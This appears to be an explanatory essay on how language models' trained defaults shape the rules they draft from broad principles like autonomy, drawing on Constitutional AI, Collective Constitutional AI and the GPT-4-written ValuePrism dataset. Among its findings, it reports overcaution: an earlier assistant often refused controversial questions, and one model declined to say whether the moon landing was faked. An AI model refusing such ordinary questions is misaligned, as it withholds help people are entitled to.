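# How a Drafting Model's Trained Defaults Affect the Rules It Writes from Broad Principles

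## From broad principles to specific rules: where a drafting model makes choices

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to meet written standards of behaviour. Those standards usually begin as principles, which are short, general statements such as "be honest" or "respect people's autonomy" that a company can publish and most people will accept. A principle gives little help with a particular conversation. Before developers can use it to train or grade a model, someone has to expand it into sub-rules for particular kinds of case, or into a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then applies these to the model's answers.

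Language models now do some of this expanding. A model in that role is a drafting model, and the full set of sub-rules it writes from one set of principles is a rulebook. Principles leave many choices open, and the drafting model makes those choices according to its trained defaults, which are what it tends to write when its instructions don't specify. If those defaults favor caution, or the moral vocabulary of one part of the world, the rulebook will too, and the people who endorsed the principles may never notice.

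### Constitutional AI

The basic method for training a model on written principles is Constitutional AI. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. In the usual method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, crowdworkers compared tens of thousands of pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and developers trained the assistant to score well with that model. Constitutional AI kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with about ten principles in plain English and a few worked examples.

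Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers give a harmful request to a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complies. They then instruct the model to criticise its answer according to a principle and to rewrite the answer to address the criticism. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model first names an app that does this, then criticises that answer as an invasion of privacy, then writes a reply advising the user against it. The researchers repeat this cycle, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tune a model on the final versions.

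In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A model then answers a multiple-choice question about which of the two better fits a given principle. Its choices are used to train a preference model, which can score any answer, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that score highly.

The model has to apply something like a sub-rule each time it chooses, though nobody writes one down. Bai and colleagues describe the second stage as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles" (LM for language model) into the preference model, which is a fair description of where the detail comes from. They said they had picked the principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research, and they thought a wider group should redo them.

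Other pipelines write their sub-rules down, so people can read and dispute them. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes one at the technology company Cisco for labelling harmful conversations. Its document on harassment alone has more than 300 lines of required elements, decision logic, boundary notes and worked examples. When a person spots a wrong label, they give a direction, for instance that professional criticism should not count as harassment. AI then rewrites the relevant passage and checks it against the rest of the document, and the person accepts the change, rejects it or asks for another.

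### Who wrote the public's constitution

Anthropic's staff chose the principles in the original method. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) started with principles from the public instead. They recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, and asked them to vote on short statements and add their own on Polis, an online platform. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

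The researchers turned those into a constitution, mostly by hand. They had already written 21 "seed" statements to show participants what a usable contribution looked like, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Moderation cut the public's statements to 275. Most of the rejected statements were duplicates, nonsense or abuse, but the researchers also removed some they thought a constitution could not implement, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity.

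The researchers then ranked the remaining statements by "group-aware consensus". The software sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes (two in this case), estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies those probabilities. A statement that one group dislikes therefore scores low even if the other group likes it. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, rather than because they considered that level of agreement sufficient. They expected training to go more smoothly with a matching number.

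Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded each one for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The rewording changed the standard as well as the grammar, because a respectful answer is no longer enough if another answer is more respectful.

Huang and colleagues call such decisions "researcher degrees of freedom" and tried to limit them by having several people work independently and by editing as little as possible. They did not try to rank the principles against each other and left trade-offs to the model. They also note that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it. So the public supplied the ideas and voted on them, the researchers decided the list's wording and length, and the model's interpretation determined what the list required in each conversation.

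A language model can also do the rewording. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 guidelines from earlier constitutions, public input and psychology, and had a model restate each one in the "Choose the response that..." form. They checked the results by hand, found that 88.5% needed no change, and edited the other 21 or so. Using a model probably does reduce the influence of researchers' biases, as they believe, but it replaces them with the model's, and a reviewer who compares each restatement with its original will notice an outright error more easily than a slant.

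### Two rules from one principle

Take the principle "respect people's autonomy" and suppose that a developer needs a sub-rule for medical questions. Here is one candidate, the disclosure rule:

> When an adult asks about a treatment, give the specific information they want, including doses, risks and options that a doctor might advise against, and leave the decision to them.

And here is another, the referral rule:

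> When an adult asks about a treatment, do not give doses or recommend options. Explain the general considerations and refer the person to a clinician, who can help them make their own informed decision.

No assistant can follow both rules. If someone on antidepressants asks how fast they can taper off without seeing a doctor, the disclosure rule requires a schedule with its risks, and the referral rule forbids the schedule. Yet people can defend either rule by appealing to autonomy. A defender of the disclosure rule can say that autonomy means having what one needs to run one's own life, and that withholding information from a competent adult is clearly paternalistic. A defender of the referral rule can say that a choice is autonomous when it is well informed and free of undue influence, and that a confident chatbot that knows nothing of the patient's history could easily steer them. Many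 readers will think one of these accounts of autonomy is much better than the other, and they may be right, but they need a theory of autonomy to justify that judgment, and the three-word principle does not provide one.

The referral rule also has a real counterpart in the guidelines that Kyrychenko and colleagues took from Anthropic, which include a preference for responses that avoid offering medical advice and keep to general questions about biology and medicine. The public may be less keen on this sort of rule. The same collection lists a statement against giving financial advice among the 20 from Collective Constitutional AI that drew the most disagreement. Financial advice is a different subject, so this is only a hint, but a drafting model that added a ban on advice by default could be settling a question on which the voters were split.

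Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, to argue that a clearly stated principle can still leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle and how much weight to give it against others. Every interpreter settles these questions with preconceptions from outside the principle. Adding more principles does not remove the problem, because each new one also needs interpreting and may conflict with existing ones.

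*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) makes the point more formally. Let $S$ be the set of answers compatible with everything in a prompt. If $S$ has more than one member, the prompt does not determine an answer, and a model that gives one anyway must be using some further criterion, $\theta$, to rank the members of $S$. In Venugopal's example, two students are considered for a scholarship. One has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and the other has an average of 8.7 and severe need. A rule that puts weight $\alpha$ on grades and $1-\alpha$ on need picks the first student when $\alpha$ is high and the second when it is low. The prompt does not specify $\alpha$, so a model that simply names a winner has chosen a value for it without disclosing the choice.

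Drafting fits this scheme well. $S$ is the set of sub-rules that fit the principle, and $\theta$ is whatever ranks the referral rule above the disclosure rule or the other way round. Readers of the finished rulebook see the chosen rule but not $\theta$. Venugopal recommends that models state the criterion or give a conditional answer. A drafting model would do this by returning both rules and the question that decides between them.

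The argument is a conjecture with no experiments behind it, and much of it follows from its strict definitions. Even if a model has to choose a member of $S$, it might choose at random, so the argument doesn't show that the model chooses the same way each time or that its training explains the choice. Both points matter a good deal for rulebooks.

### How much the principles leave open

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured the gap for a related task, choosing the better of two answers. They borrow the term "discretion" from law, where judges must decide cases that the statutes do not settle. Alignment discretion is the latitude that human or machine annotators have in deciding which output is better under a set of principles.

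For each principle $c$ and each pair of answers, $\text{Pref}_c$ is 1 if the first answer fits the principle better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. Consensus means that at least one principle favours an answer and no other principle favours its rival, so the annotator has no legitimate choice to make. Conflict means that two principles favour opposite answers, and the annotator has to decide which principle wins. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" does more to refer the user to an expert. Indifference means that every principle scores 0, so the reason for preferring either answer must come from outside the list.

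The team applied these definitions to two public datasets of human preferences, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They used the 21 seed statements from Collective Constitutional AI as principles. These statements are the researchers' examples, not the constitution the public voted for. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to determine which answer each principle favoured.

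| Dataset | Consensus | Conflict | Indifference | Consensus cases where the human label went the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | 50.7% | 16.3% | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 39.1% | 13.5% | 47.4% | 14.4% |

The 21 principles settled about half the comparisons in one dataset and two fifths in the other. Buyl and colleagues call the cases in the last column "arbitrary", which seems harsh because the people who labelled HH-RLHF never saw the principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about harm. GPT-4o went against a consensus among the principles less than 1% of the time, but it had also interpreted each principle, so that figure mostly measures GPT-4o's consistency with itself.

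They also ranked the principles by which tend to win when two conflict, using a method like chess ratings. On HH-RLHF, the human annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had broadly similar rankings that differed from the humans', with support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. GPT-4o put 35% of the pairs of principles in a different order from the human annotators, Claude 37% and DeepSeek 53%. On the Peking data the gaps were smaller (25%, 22% and 16%), and DeepSeek, which gives more weight to being helpful than the other two, was the closest to the humans. This suggests that the models have similar priorities but also some real differences, though all three are from 2024 and the task was choosing answers, which is different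 from writing rules.

For drafting, these shares probably understate the problem. The scheme assumes an oracle that identifies without error which answer a principle favours, so the counts leave out any ambiguity within a principle. If autonomy were the only principle and one answer were written under each of the two medical rules, GPT-4o would apply some reading of autonomy, and the pair would be counted as consensus. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging even one principle can itself take discretion. The large share of indifference, on the other hand, partly reflects a short and generic list of principles. Adding more would reduce indifference but increase conflict.

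The form of the request may also affect the rules a model writes. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested models on questions where people have no consensus. The models could give nuanced assessments in open-ended answers but tended to take a side when they acted as judges or debaters. Writing a single usable rule is more like judging than answering an open-ended question, so a request for one may well lead a drafting model to settle questions it would otherwise leave open.

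More detailed rules reduce the discretion of whoever applies them. When Berlin and Swanda gave six models one-paragraph definitions of three kinds of harmful content, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the models and the category. With the full documents, disagreement among the strongest models fell below 3 per 1,000. By their account, models given a short definition fall back on training priors, and human annotators fall back on institutional memory. But the drafter of detailed rules makes choices that the judges would otherwise have made, and close agreement among judges is not evidence that the drafter chose as the public would have.

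### Where a drafting model's choices come from

Some defaults come from pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If most medical writing for the public ends by telling the reader to see a doctor, a model trained on it will tend to write sub-rules that call for the same advice, even before anyone has trained it to be careful.

Preference and safety tuning, which come afterwards, add defaults of their own. Bai and colleagues report that the assistant in Anthropic's earlier work with human feedback often refused controversial questions, and they traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training two models with the same pretraining data, helpfulness data and random seed, changing only the constitution.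 When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to answer, while the model trained on the public's constitution explained why the scientific consensus is that it was real. The researchers had designed their prompts to bring out differences, so the example doesn't show how often this happens, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness overall. It does show that the text used in tuning can change what a model will say. One way to test whether the same habit carries over into the rules a model writes is to draft with a model that has had no safety tuning.

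Anything the drafting prompt contributes to the rules should be attributed to the prompt's author, not to the model's training. Bai and colleagues rightly count their worked examples as part of the constitution, since a model will imitate an example at least as readily as it follows an instruction. If the sample sub-rule in a prompt ends with "and suggest consulting a professional", twenty new sub-rules may end that way because of the example. To separate the effects of the prompt and the training, a researcher can change the model while keeping the prompt fixed, then change the examples while keeping the model fixed.

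### What counts as leakage

A drafting model must add content to a principle to be useful. The added content is leakage if the principle does not require it, it recurs across drafts, and the people who endorsed the principle did not choose it.

Suppose a model turns "respect people's autonomy" into the referral rule. The principle does not require that rule, because the disclosure rule fits too. Models choose their words partly at random, so a referral rule that appears in one draft out of twenty is noise, while one that appears in eighteen is a default. But if the people who endorsed the principle had also voted for a statement that AI should leave medical advice to doctors, the referral rule would reflect their decision, however often it appeared.

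This last condition is the hardest to check, because usually nobody asked the endorsers about the specific rule. People who approved only the broad principle chose neither rule, so their approval cannot count as approval of whichever one the model wrote. Huang and colleagues suggest collecting principles at several levels of detail, or having people judge how a model should behave in particular cases. Either would give a drafter more definite guidance. Calling the referral rule leakage means only that the endorsers did not decide on it, not that it is an error. The rule might prevent real harm, and they might well adopt it if asked.

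Human drafters would not do this work from a neutral position either. Collective Constitutional AI involved human judgment calls at every step, and Razeghi would say that no one can read a principle without making them. People are also not especially consistent when they apply detailed rules. Berlin and Swanda had three people and three models label the same conversations for non-violent crime using the same long document. The people were not unanimous about the user's intent in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for the models. Every draft reflects some priors, so a model's draft should be compared with what human drafters would write from the same principles.

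That comparison has to cover many people and many uses of a model. Buyl and colleagues point out that human annotators differ in background and politics, while algorithmic discretion is less diverse and a deployed system can repeat a choice across millions of conversations. In drafting, too, a hundred people writing rules on medical questions would probably split between disclosure and referral, but they might all end up with the same rule if they used the same drafting model.

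## ValuePrism: values, rights and duties written by GPT-4

ValuePrism is a collection of about 218,000 short moral considerations that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, wrote for 31,000 mostly everyday situations. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues built it partly to find out which human values, rights and duties large language models already contain (*Value Kaleidoscope*, 2023). Each entry is a situated value, meaning a value, right or duty as it applies to one situation, with a label for whether it counts for or against the action.

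A situated value doesn't settle what to do when it conflicts with another, so it is not yet a sub-rule. But anyone drafting a sub-rule has to choose which considerations belong in the case, and ValuePrism records GPT-4's choices in 31,000 cases. The researchers showed samples of the output to two groups of people, who judged it rather differently.

### How the researchers built the dataset

The situations came from Delphi, an earlier model that gave moral verdicts on situations people typed into its public demo. Users submitted 1.3 million of them between 2021 and 2023. Sorensen and colleagues gave Flan-T5, an open model from Google, a few labelled examples picked from these queries, then used it to discard entries that were not actions or had nothing to do with morality. They removed questions by keyword matching. A disproportionate share of the queries was toxic or sexually explicit, so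 they drew 95% of the final set from the milder ones.

The 31,000 situations that remained still reflect what people like to ask a moral chatbot. The largest cluster, with 732 situations, is about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Smaller clusters are about the trolley problem, killing bears and saving mosquitoes.

For every situation, GPT-4 received the same instructions to list "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", even if they conflicted. The prompt defined values as goods or ideals that people pursue, rights as entitlements or claims against others or society, and duties as moral obligations to others or to society. GPT-4 had to explain each item in one to three sentences and label it as supporting the action, opposing it, or "either" if it could go both ways. If it found nothing relevant under a heading, it had to write "N/A", as it did for rights when the situation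 was calling your dad on his birthday.

The published prompt gave GPT-4 a blank output template and no sample answer to imitate. Its definitions do include the researchers' own examples, with happiness, well-being, justice and freedom as values; education, healthcare and free speech as rights; and charity to the poor as a duty. If these ideas are prominent in the output, that is partly because of the prompt. GPT-4 also listed a variety of opposing considerations because the researchers told it to. Given what *Arbiters of Ambivalence* found about models acting as judges, GPT-4 might well have written something more one-sided if asked for a single rule.

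The whole run cost $1,043.80 and produced about seven items per situation.

| Type | Items | Distinct items | Average per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 |

GPT-4 used each distinct value about 23 times on average. Some repetition is inevitable, since a value like honesty comes up in many situations and has a limited number of names. Nobody wrote a human set for comparison, so we don't know whether people would have used a wider range of values. Sorensen and colleagues report only their impression that their own lists were more accurate but GPT-4's were often broader.

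Training may narrow the range. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, reports that current instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes models converge on a few answers to questions that have many valid ones. Those experiments did not use ValuePrism, so they don't show how much of its repetition comes from tuning.

### One situation in full

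A user of the Delphi demo submitted "Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital". GPT-4 wrote eight items for it, with explanations paraphrased below.

| Type | Item | Label | GPT-4's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Safety | Opposes | Speeding puts the driver, passengers and others at risk |
| Value | Well-being | Supports | The wife may need medical care urgently |
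| Value | Respect for the law | Opposes | Living in a society with rules includes obeying traffic laws |
| Right | Access to healthcare | Supports | The wife has a right to timely treatment |
| Right | Safety | Opposes | Other people have a right not to be endangered |
| Duty | Protect one's family | Supports | A spouse has to secure medical care when it is needed |
| Duty | Obey the law | Opposes | Citizens have to follow regulations, including speed limits |
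| Duty | Drive responsibly | Opposes | Drivers have to respect the safety of others on the road |

This is a sensible list. Its most obvious omission is whether an ambulance would be quicker, which is a practical question rather than a value, a right or a duty.

Five items oppose the action and three support it, but several overlap. Three concern danger on the road, two concern the law and three concern the wife. A drafter who simply counted items would count the danger three times because it can appear under each of the prompt's three headings.

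The list doesn't determine a sub-rule either. One drafter could write "never help a user exceed the speed limit", and another could write "in a medical emergency, help the user reach a hospital as fast as possible and mention the danger to others". Both could cite the same eight items but weigh them differently, and ValuePrism does not contain weights.

The labels also involve judgment. For "giving support to a drug addict", GPT-4 listed compassion, responsibility and the right to health as supporting the action. It labelled safety, personal autonomy and the duty not to enable the addiction further as "either", and it marked nothing as opposing. A stricter drafter could easily have counted the risk of enabling an addiction as opposing the action. GPT-4 doesn't seem reflexively cautious here, though a single case can't establish a tendency.

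### Approval by crowdworkers and agreement by the public

Sorensen and colleagues first checked the quality of about 3,000 situations, a tenth of the dataset, on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Three crowdworkers judged each item, with instructions to approve it if it was relevant, made sense and was a reasonable thing for someone to think, even if they disagreed with it. All three approved 91% of the items and accepted the "support", "oppose" or "either" label in 87% of cases. They could also tick a box to report a missing value, right or duty and describe it, but did so only 0.35% of the time.

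The 91% is less informative than it looks. The crowdworkers' individual judgments were favourable 97% of the time, and if three people each approved 97% of items at random, without reading them, all three would approve $0.97^3$, or the same 91%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for the labels.

Sorensen and colleagues rightly point out that kappa is often low when nearly all the answers are the same. Still, the crowdworkers rarely rejected the same items, so their votes are a poor guide to which entries are bad. There may be very few bad ones. The instructions also told workers not to worry if they found no bad examples, which may have made it easier to keep answering yes.

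For the demographic study, the researchers recruited 613 people through CloudResearch, which can target particular groups, and tried especially to reach marginalised groups. The participants gave about 31,000 judgments on 683 claims from 100 situations, or roughly 45 per claim. They marked whether they personally agreed with each claim, then said whether the claims left out any of their opinions or perspectives. On average they agreed with 81% of the claims, and they reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

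Most of the difference between the two studies probably comes from their asking different questions. Someone who thinks tenants owe their landlords no gratitude can approve a "duty of gratitude" as something a person might believe, but will reject it when asked for their own view. The fair comparison is therefore between 97% of individual judgments and 81%, and a drop of that size is not surprising.

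The gap in missing perspectives is much larger, nearly a factor of 90. On Mechanical Turk, a worker had to notice an omission while filling in a long form about something else, then tick an optional box and write an explanation. In the demographic study, the question appeared on its own screen below a list of all the claims, and people are more likely to think of something when asked directly.

The free-text answers also need careful interpretation. Sorensen and colleagues read them by hand and recorded whether each reported a missing perspective, leaving out blanks and replies such as "I agree with it all". They report that many of the answers they counted are just "Yes", with no mention of what is missing. Others are hard to turn into a value, right or duty, such as "Take care of orphan is not wrong". So 30% probably overstates how often GPT-4 left out something identifiable, and 0.35%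 almost certainly understates it.

The researchers treat the answers that don't fit as a weakness of their framework, because not every moral perspective is a value, right or duty. That limitation comes from the format they chose, so it would have affected human drafters too.

Personal agreement is the more useful measure for someone writing a rulebook. A developer who says that a rule follows from public principles needs people to accept it, not just to recognize that somebody could hold the view behind it. But agreeing that safety matters to a decision is much weaker than agreeing to a rule that puts safety first.

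Everyone who saw these items agreed that encouraging people to prevent theft can promote personal responsibility, and that management has a duty to act if Mike broke company policy. The lowest agreement was 8%, for the suggestion that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord. Only 24% agreed that killing a potato to save a frog could show a lack of respect for nature, and the same share agreed that justice supports Somali pirates who ransom a ship to feed their families. These last three suggestions seem far-fetched, which is a predictable result of asking GPT-4 for every value that anyone might hold.

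### Did groups differ?

The researchers compared people by age, gender, race, political orientation, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education. They ran 32 statistical tests on agreement and missing perspectives, and two gave p-values below 0.05. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective (p = 0.021), and straight people were less likely to (p = 0.029). Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 32 tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0016, and neither result meets that threshold.

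This null result is weak evidence that GPT-4 represents the groups equally well. Some groups were tiny, with seven Buddhists, three Hindus and two Muslims, and tests on groups this small would detect only enormous differences. The published breakdowns by age, gender and politics also each add up to 468 people, well short of 613.

Average agreement is also a poor measure of slant in this dataset. GPT-4 listed considerations on both sides, so a liberal and a conservative could each accept four fifths of the items but reject different ones. Average agreement was 83% among liberals and 80% among conservatives, yet some items divided them sharply.

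| Situation | Claim | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributing rich people's land to poor people | It may lead to more efficient use of the land | 11 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Aiding a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 | There is a duty to protect life, even a fugitive's | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia | It infringes the right to life if the weapons kill civilians | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
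| Giving people things for free | It may undermine personal responsibility | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
| Hugging someone | There may be a duty to follow social norms | 13 of 22 | 13 of 13 |

Sorensen and colleagues picked these examples because they were the most divisive of the 683, and the numbers are small, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. Most of the gaps run in the direction one would expect from American politics. They also suggest how a slant could get into a rulebook even if the list of considerations is balanced. A drafter that turned the efficiency claim into a rule and dropped the claim about personal responsibility would please one side, and the average agreement rates would not reveal this.

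### Is the dataset Western?

The demographic study can't resolve this, because every participant was in the United States. If GPT-4 had picked up distinctively American defaults, Americans would be the most likely to accept them, so the study would still have found high agreement. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they hope to extend the study to other countries. They also warn that data from GPT-4 "may be limited to the values of certain majority groups".

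The suspicion is plausible, since *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found Western or English-speaking biases in language models. But a bias in a model's survey answers may not appear in a list it writes under instructions to include every side.

The researchers' best evidence of ValuePrism's breadth is a comparison with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They extracted 41 rights from the declaration, used a language model to find the 20 closest ValuePrism entries for each, and checked by hand whether any matched. They found matches for all but one right (97.5%).

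The exception was the right to privacy, but GPT-4 wrote "Right to privacy" for a situation about declaring one's full income to the tax authorities. The search probably missed it, so the actual coverage may be complete.

The test is lenient, however. A right counts if it appears just once among 49,000 entries, and some matches are loose. For instance, the Declaration's entitlement to a social and international order in which rights can be realised matched "The right to freedom". The test also doesn't measure frequency, so GPT-4 could mention every right in the Declaration and still bring up individual autonomy a hundred times for each mention of a parent's authority. And the Declaration is a single framework built around what individuals may claim, so covering it shows breadth only within that framework. People whose tradition starts from obligations to family, community or God might find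 important things missing.

A few details count against a crude version of the criticism. GPT-4 wrote nearly 50% more duties than rights, although the researchers had asked for both in the same way. Duties to family and to the community both form large clusters in the data.

The labels could contain a subtler skew. For "Marrying a woman with a nice personality", GPT-4 wrote that the right to choose one's own spouse supports the action. It also listed a duty to consider whether both families would welcome and respect the partner, but labelled it "either", meaning it could count for or against the action depending on the circumstances. People in a society where parents normally arrange marriages might reverse those labels. The "either" label is defensible, since the situation doesn't mention what the families think, and one example proves nothing about the other 218,000. Showing items like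 this to people in several countries could reveal whether there is a pattern.

The most relevant later analysis of ValuePrism, *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026), sorted its entries into the ten categories of a standard theory of values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored how central each category was to an entry from 1 to 5, and the researchers assigned every category that scored 4 or more. Ten psychologists then checked 3,000 of the assignments and judged 95% of them correct.

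Parappan and Henao used this mapping to check whether a model's predictions of the support and oppose labels are equally reliable in every category. They did not use it to test for cultural skew, though it could be the start of such a test. They report that stimulation, which covers novelty and excitement, accounts for less than 0.1% of the duties. That small share may result from the ValuePrism researchers' request for duties rather than from cultural skew, because a duty to seek excitement is a strange idea in any culture.

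They also grouped the duties by the similarity of GPT-4's explanations, settled on three groups, and had GPT-4o summarise each. One centres on care and compassion, one on dignity, autonomy and fairness, and one is a "protective, law-abiding, harm-averse ethic". Only the third sounds like the cautious default that critics worry about. Many of the situations involve theft, violence or danger, and people would presumably write cautious duties for those too.

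The mapping has no human baseline. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used one for a different task and found that the morals models write for stories overrepresent security and benevolence, and underrepresent power, achievement and hedonism, compared with morals that people write. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for ValuePrism or measured its cultural skew in any other way, such as by asking people outside the United States whether they agree with its items.

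Americans' approval would be a poor substitute for the views of people from other cultures. Yao and colleagues collected values from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found that estimates of one community's values shift when respondents from another culture stand in for its members. They also point out that datasets of many defensible perspectives often include little evidence of which communities hold them. This fairly describes ValuePrism, where GPT-4 wrote every perspective.

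### How GPT-4's defaults pass to a student model

Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido, a family of open models with between 60 million and 11 billion parameters, on ValuePrism, so Kaleido learned from text that GPT-4 wrote. Given a situation, Kaleido can generate values, rights and duties, explain them, predict whether they support or oppose the action, and score their relevance.

The relevance score shows most clearly what the student model learned from GPT-4. For each situation, the researchers used the items GPT-4 had written about it as relevant examples, and items it had written about other situations as irrelevant ones. For instance, punctuality served as an irrelevant value for the situation of making a dinner that nobody else likes.

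Most of these examples are surely right. But the procedure can't distinguish a consideration that doesn't matter from one that GPT-4 failed to mention. Suppose GPT-4 rarely mentioned parents' wishes when writing about choosing a career. Kaleido would then learn that parents' wishes have little to do with careers, and a developer who used its scores to filter a draft would remove references to those wishes, even ones a person had added.

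Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Kaleido's training objective is closer to predicting whether GPT-4 would have written an item than whether a person would find it relevant. To test how well the two match, they collected 18 human judgments on each of about 700 items and compared the share of people who found an item relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlations were clearly above zero, ranging from 0.25 to 0.31 across the five model sizes, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

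Larger versions of Kaleido were much better at imitating GPT-4 but no closer to human judgments. The 60-million-parameter version distinguished GPT-4's items for a situation from the others 66% of the time, and the 11-billion-parameter version did so 89% of the time. The correlation with human judgments was 0.28 for the smaller model and 0.25 for the larger. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that the largest model is overconfident.

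The correlations may make the mismatch look worse than it is, though. All 700 items came from GPT-4, and people found most of them relevant, so there was little variation for Kaleido's score to predict. A better test would include considerations written by people, especially ones that GPT-4 tends to leave out.

The student can also turn its list into a verdict, and there the missing weights become a practical problem. For an action $a$, the system adds up the items it has generated:

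$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a)\, V(v \mid a)$$

Here $R(v \mid a)$ is the relevance of item $v$ to the action, and $V(v \mid a)$ is its valence, which is positive if the item supports the action and negative if it opposes it. If, for simplicity, each of GPT-4's eight items about speeding to the hospital has a relevance of 1 and a valence of +1 or −1, the total is $3 - 5 = -2$. The verdict goes against the driver, and the total includes danger to others three times. Kaleido removes near-duplicates, but only within each type (values, rights or duties), so a value of safety and a right to safety would both remain.

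Such sums match human verdicts better on some datasets than on others. On Moral Stories, a dataset of everyday moral choices, Kaleido's verdicts were right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. On Social Chemistry, a collection of social norms, they were right 48% of the time, barely better than the 47% baseline. Fitting a simple statistical correction to the human labels raised accuracy on Social Chemistry to 63%. This suggests that the list contained useful information about what people thought, but that human data was needed to predict their verdicts from it.

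The researchers also worried that a model trained to list both sides would invent a case for anything. They wrote ten plainly good actions and ten plainly bad ones, such as genocide and neglecting your child, and Kaleido produced nothing in favour of the bad ones or against the good ones. The researchers acknowledge that twenty extreme cases are a small test, but the result is reassuring.

GPT-4's judgments can reach other models less visibly. Parappan and Henao list ValuePrism among datasets with "rater rationales", as if the explanations came from human raters. One of their aims is to preserve minority opinions, which they define as labels that differ from the most common label for the same situation. In ValuePrism, GPT-4 wrote all those labels. If it marked five items as opposing an action and three as supporting it, the three become the minority opinion. Parappan and Henao's method may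 be good, and they also test it on datasets with human raters, but within three years of ValuePrism's release they were treating one model's list of pros and cons as a record of human disagreement.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo as drafters

GPT-4 wrote all of ValuePrism's values, rights and duties, so the dataset can't show whether another model would have written something different. Sorensen and colleagues do report one small comparison, run mainly to evaluate Kaleido. Each system listed values, rights and duties for 200 situations. For each situation, two annotators compared each system's list with GPT-4's, without seeing any explanations or labels. They chose the more accurate list, the more complete one and the one they preferred overall. One of the systems was GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's earlier and cheaper model.

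| System | Items per situation | Preferred overall to GPT-4 | More accurate | More complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (baseline) | 7.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.0 | 39.5% | 39.8% | 49.0% |
| Kaleido, 3 billion parameters | 8.2 | 55.5% | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| The same, set to write longer lists | 11.1 | 58.0% | 69.0% | 86.1% |
| The same, set to write shorter lists | 5.0 | 39.0% | 32.4% | 27.4% |

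GPT-3.5-turbo lost to GPT-4 even though it wrote one more item per situation and the annotators seem to have liked long lists. When the researchers changed only Kaleido's settings, its longer lists won on every measure, including accuracy, which extra items might be expected to lower. Even with the extra item, the annotators found GPT-3.5-turbo's lists only as complete as GPT-4's, and less accurate.

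Individual judgments were noisy. Across all the systems, two annotators comparing the same pair of lists agreed on the overall preference 57% of the time. But a win rate of 39.5% over 400 judgments is too far from 50% to be due to chance.

So the choice of drafter made a difference that people could detect from the names of the items alone. This doesn't show that the two models have different values, because GPT-3.5-turbo was a weaker model and may have drafted a clumsier version of the same list. To find out, someone would have to code which values each model included and omitted, and have each model write several lists for the same situation to separate its habits from random variation. Sorensen and colleagues didn't need to do either for their purposes. Both models are also several generations old and come from one company, so they are a poor guide to how much current models from different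 developers would differ.

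## DailyDilemmas: company principles translated into competing values

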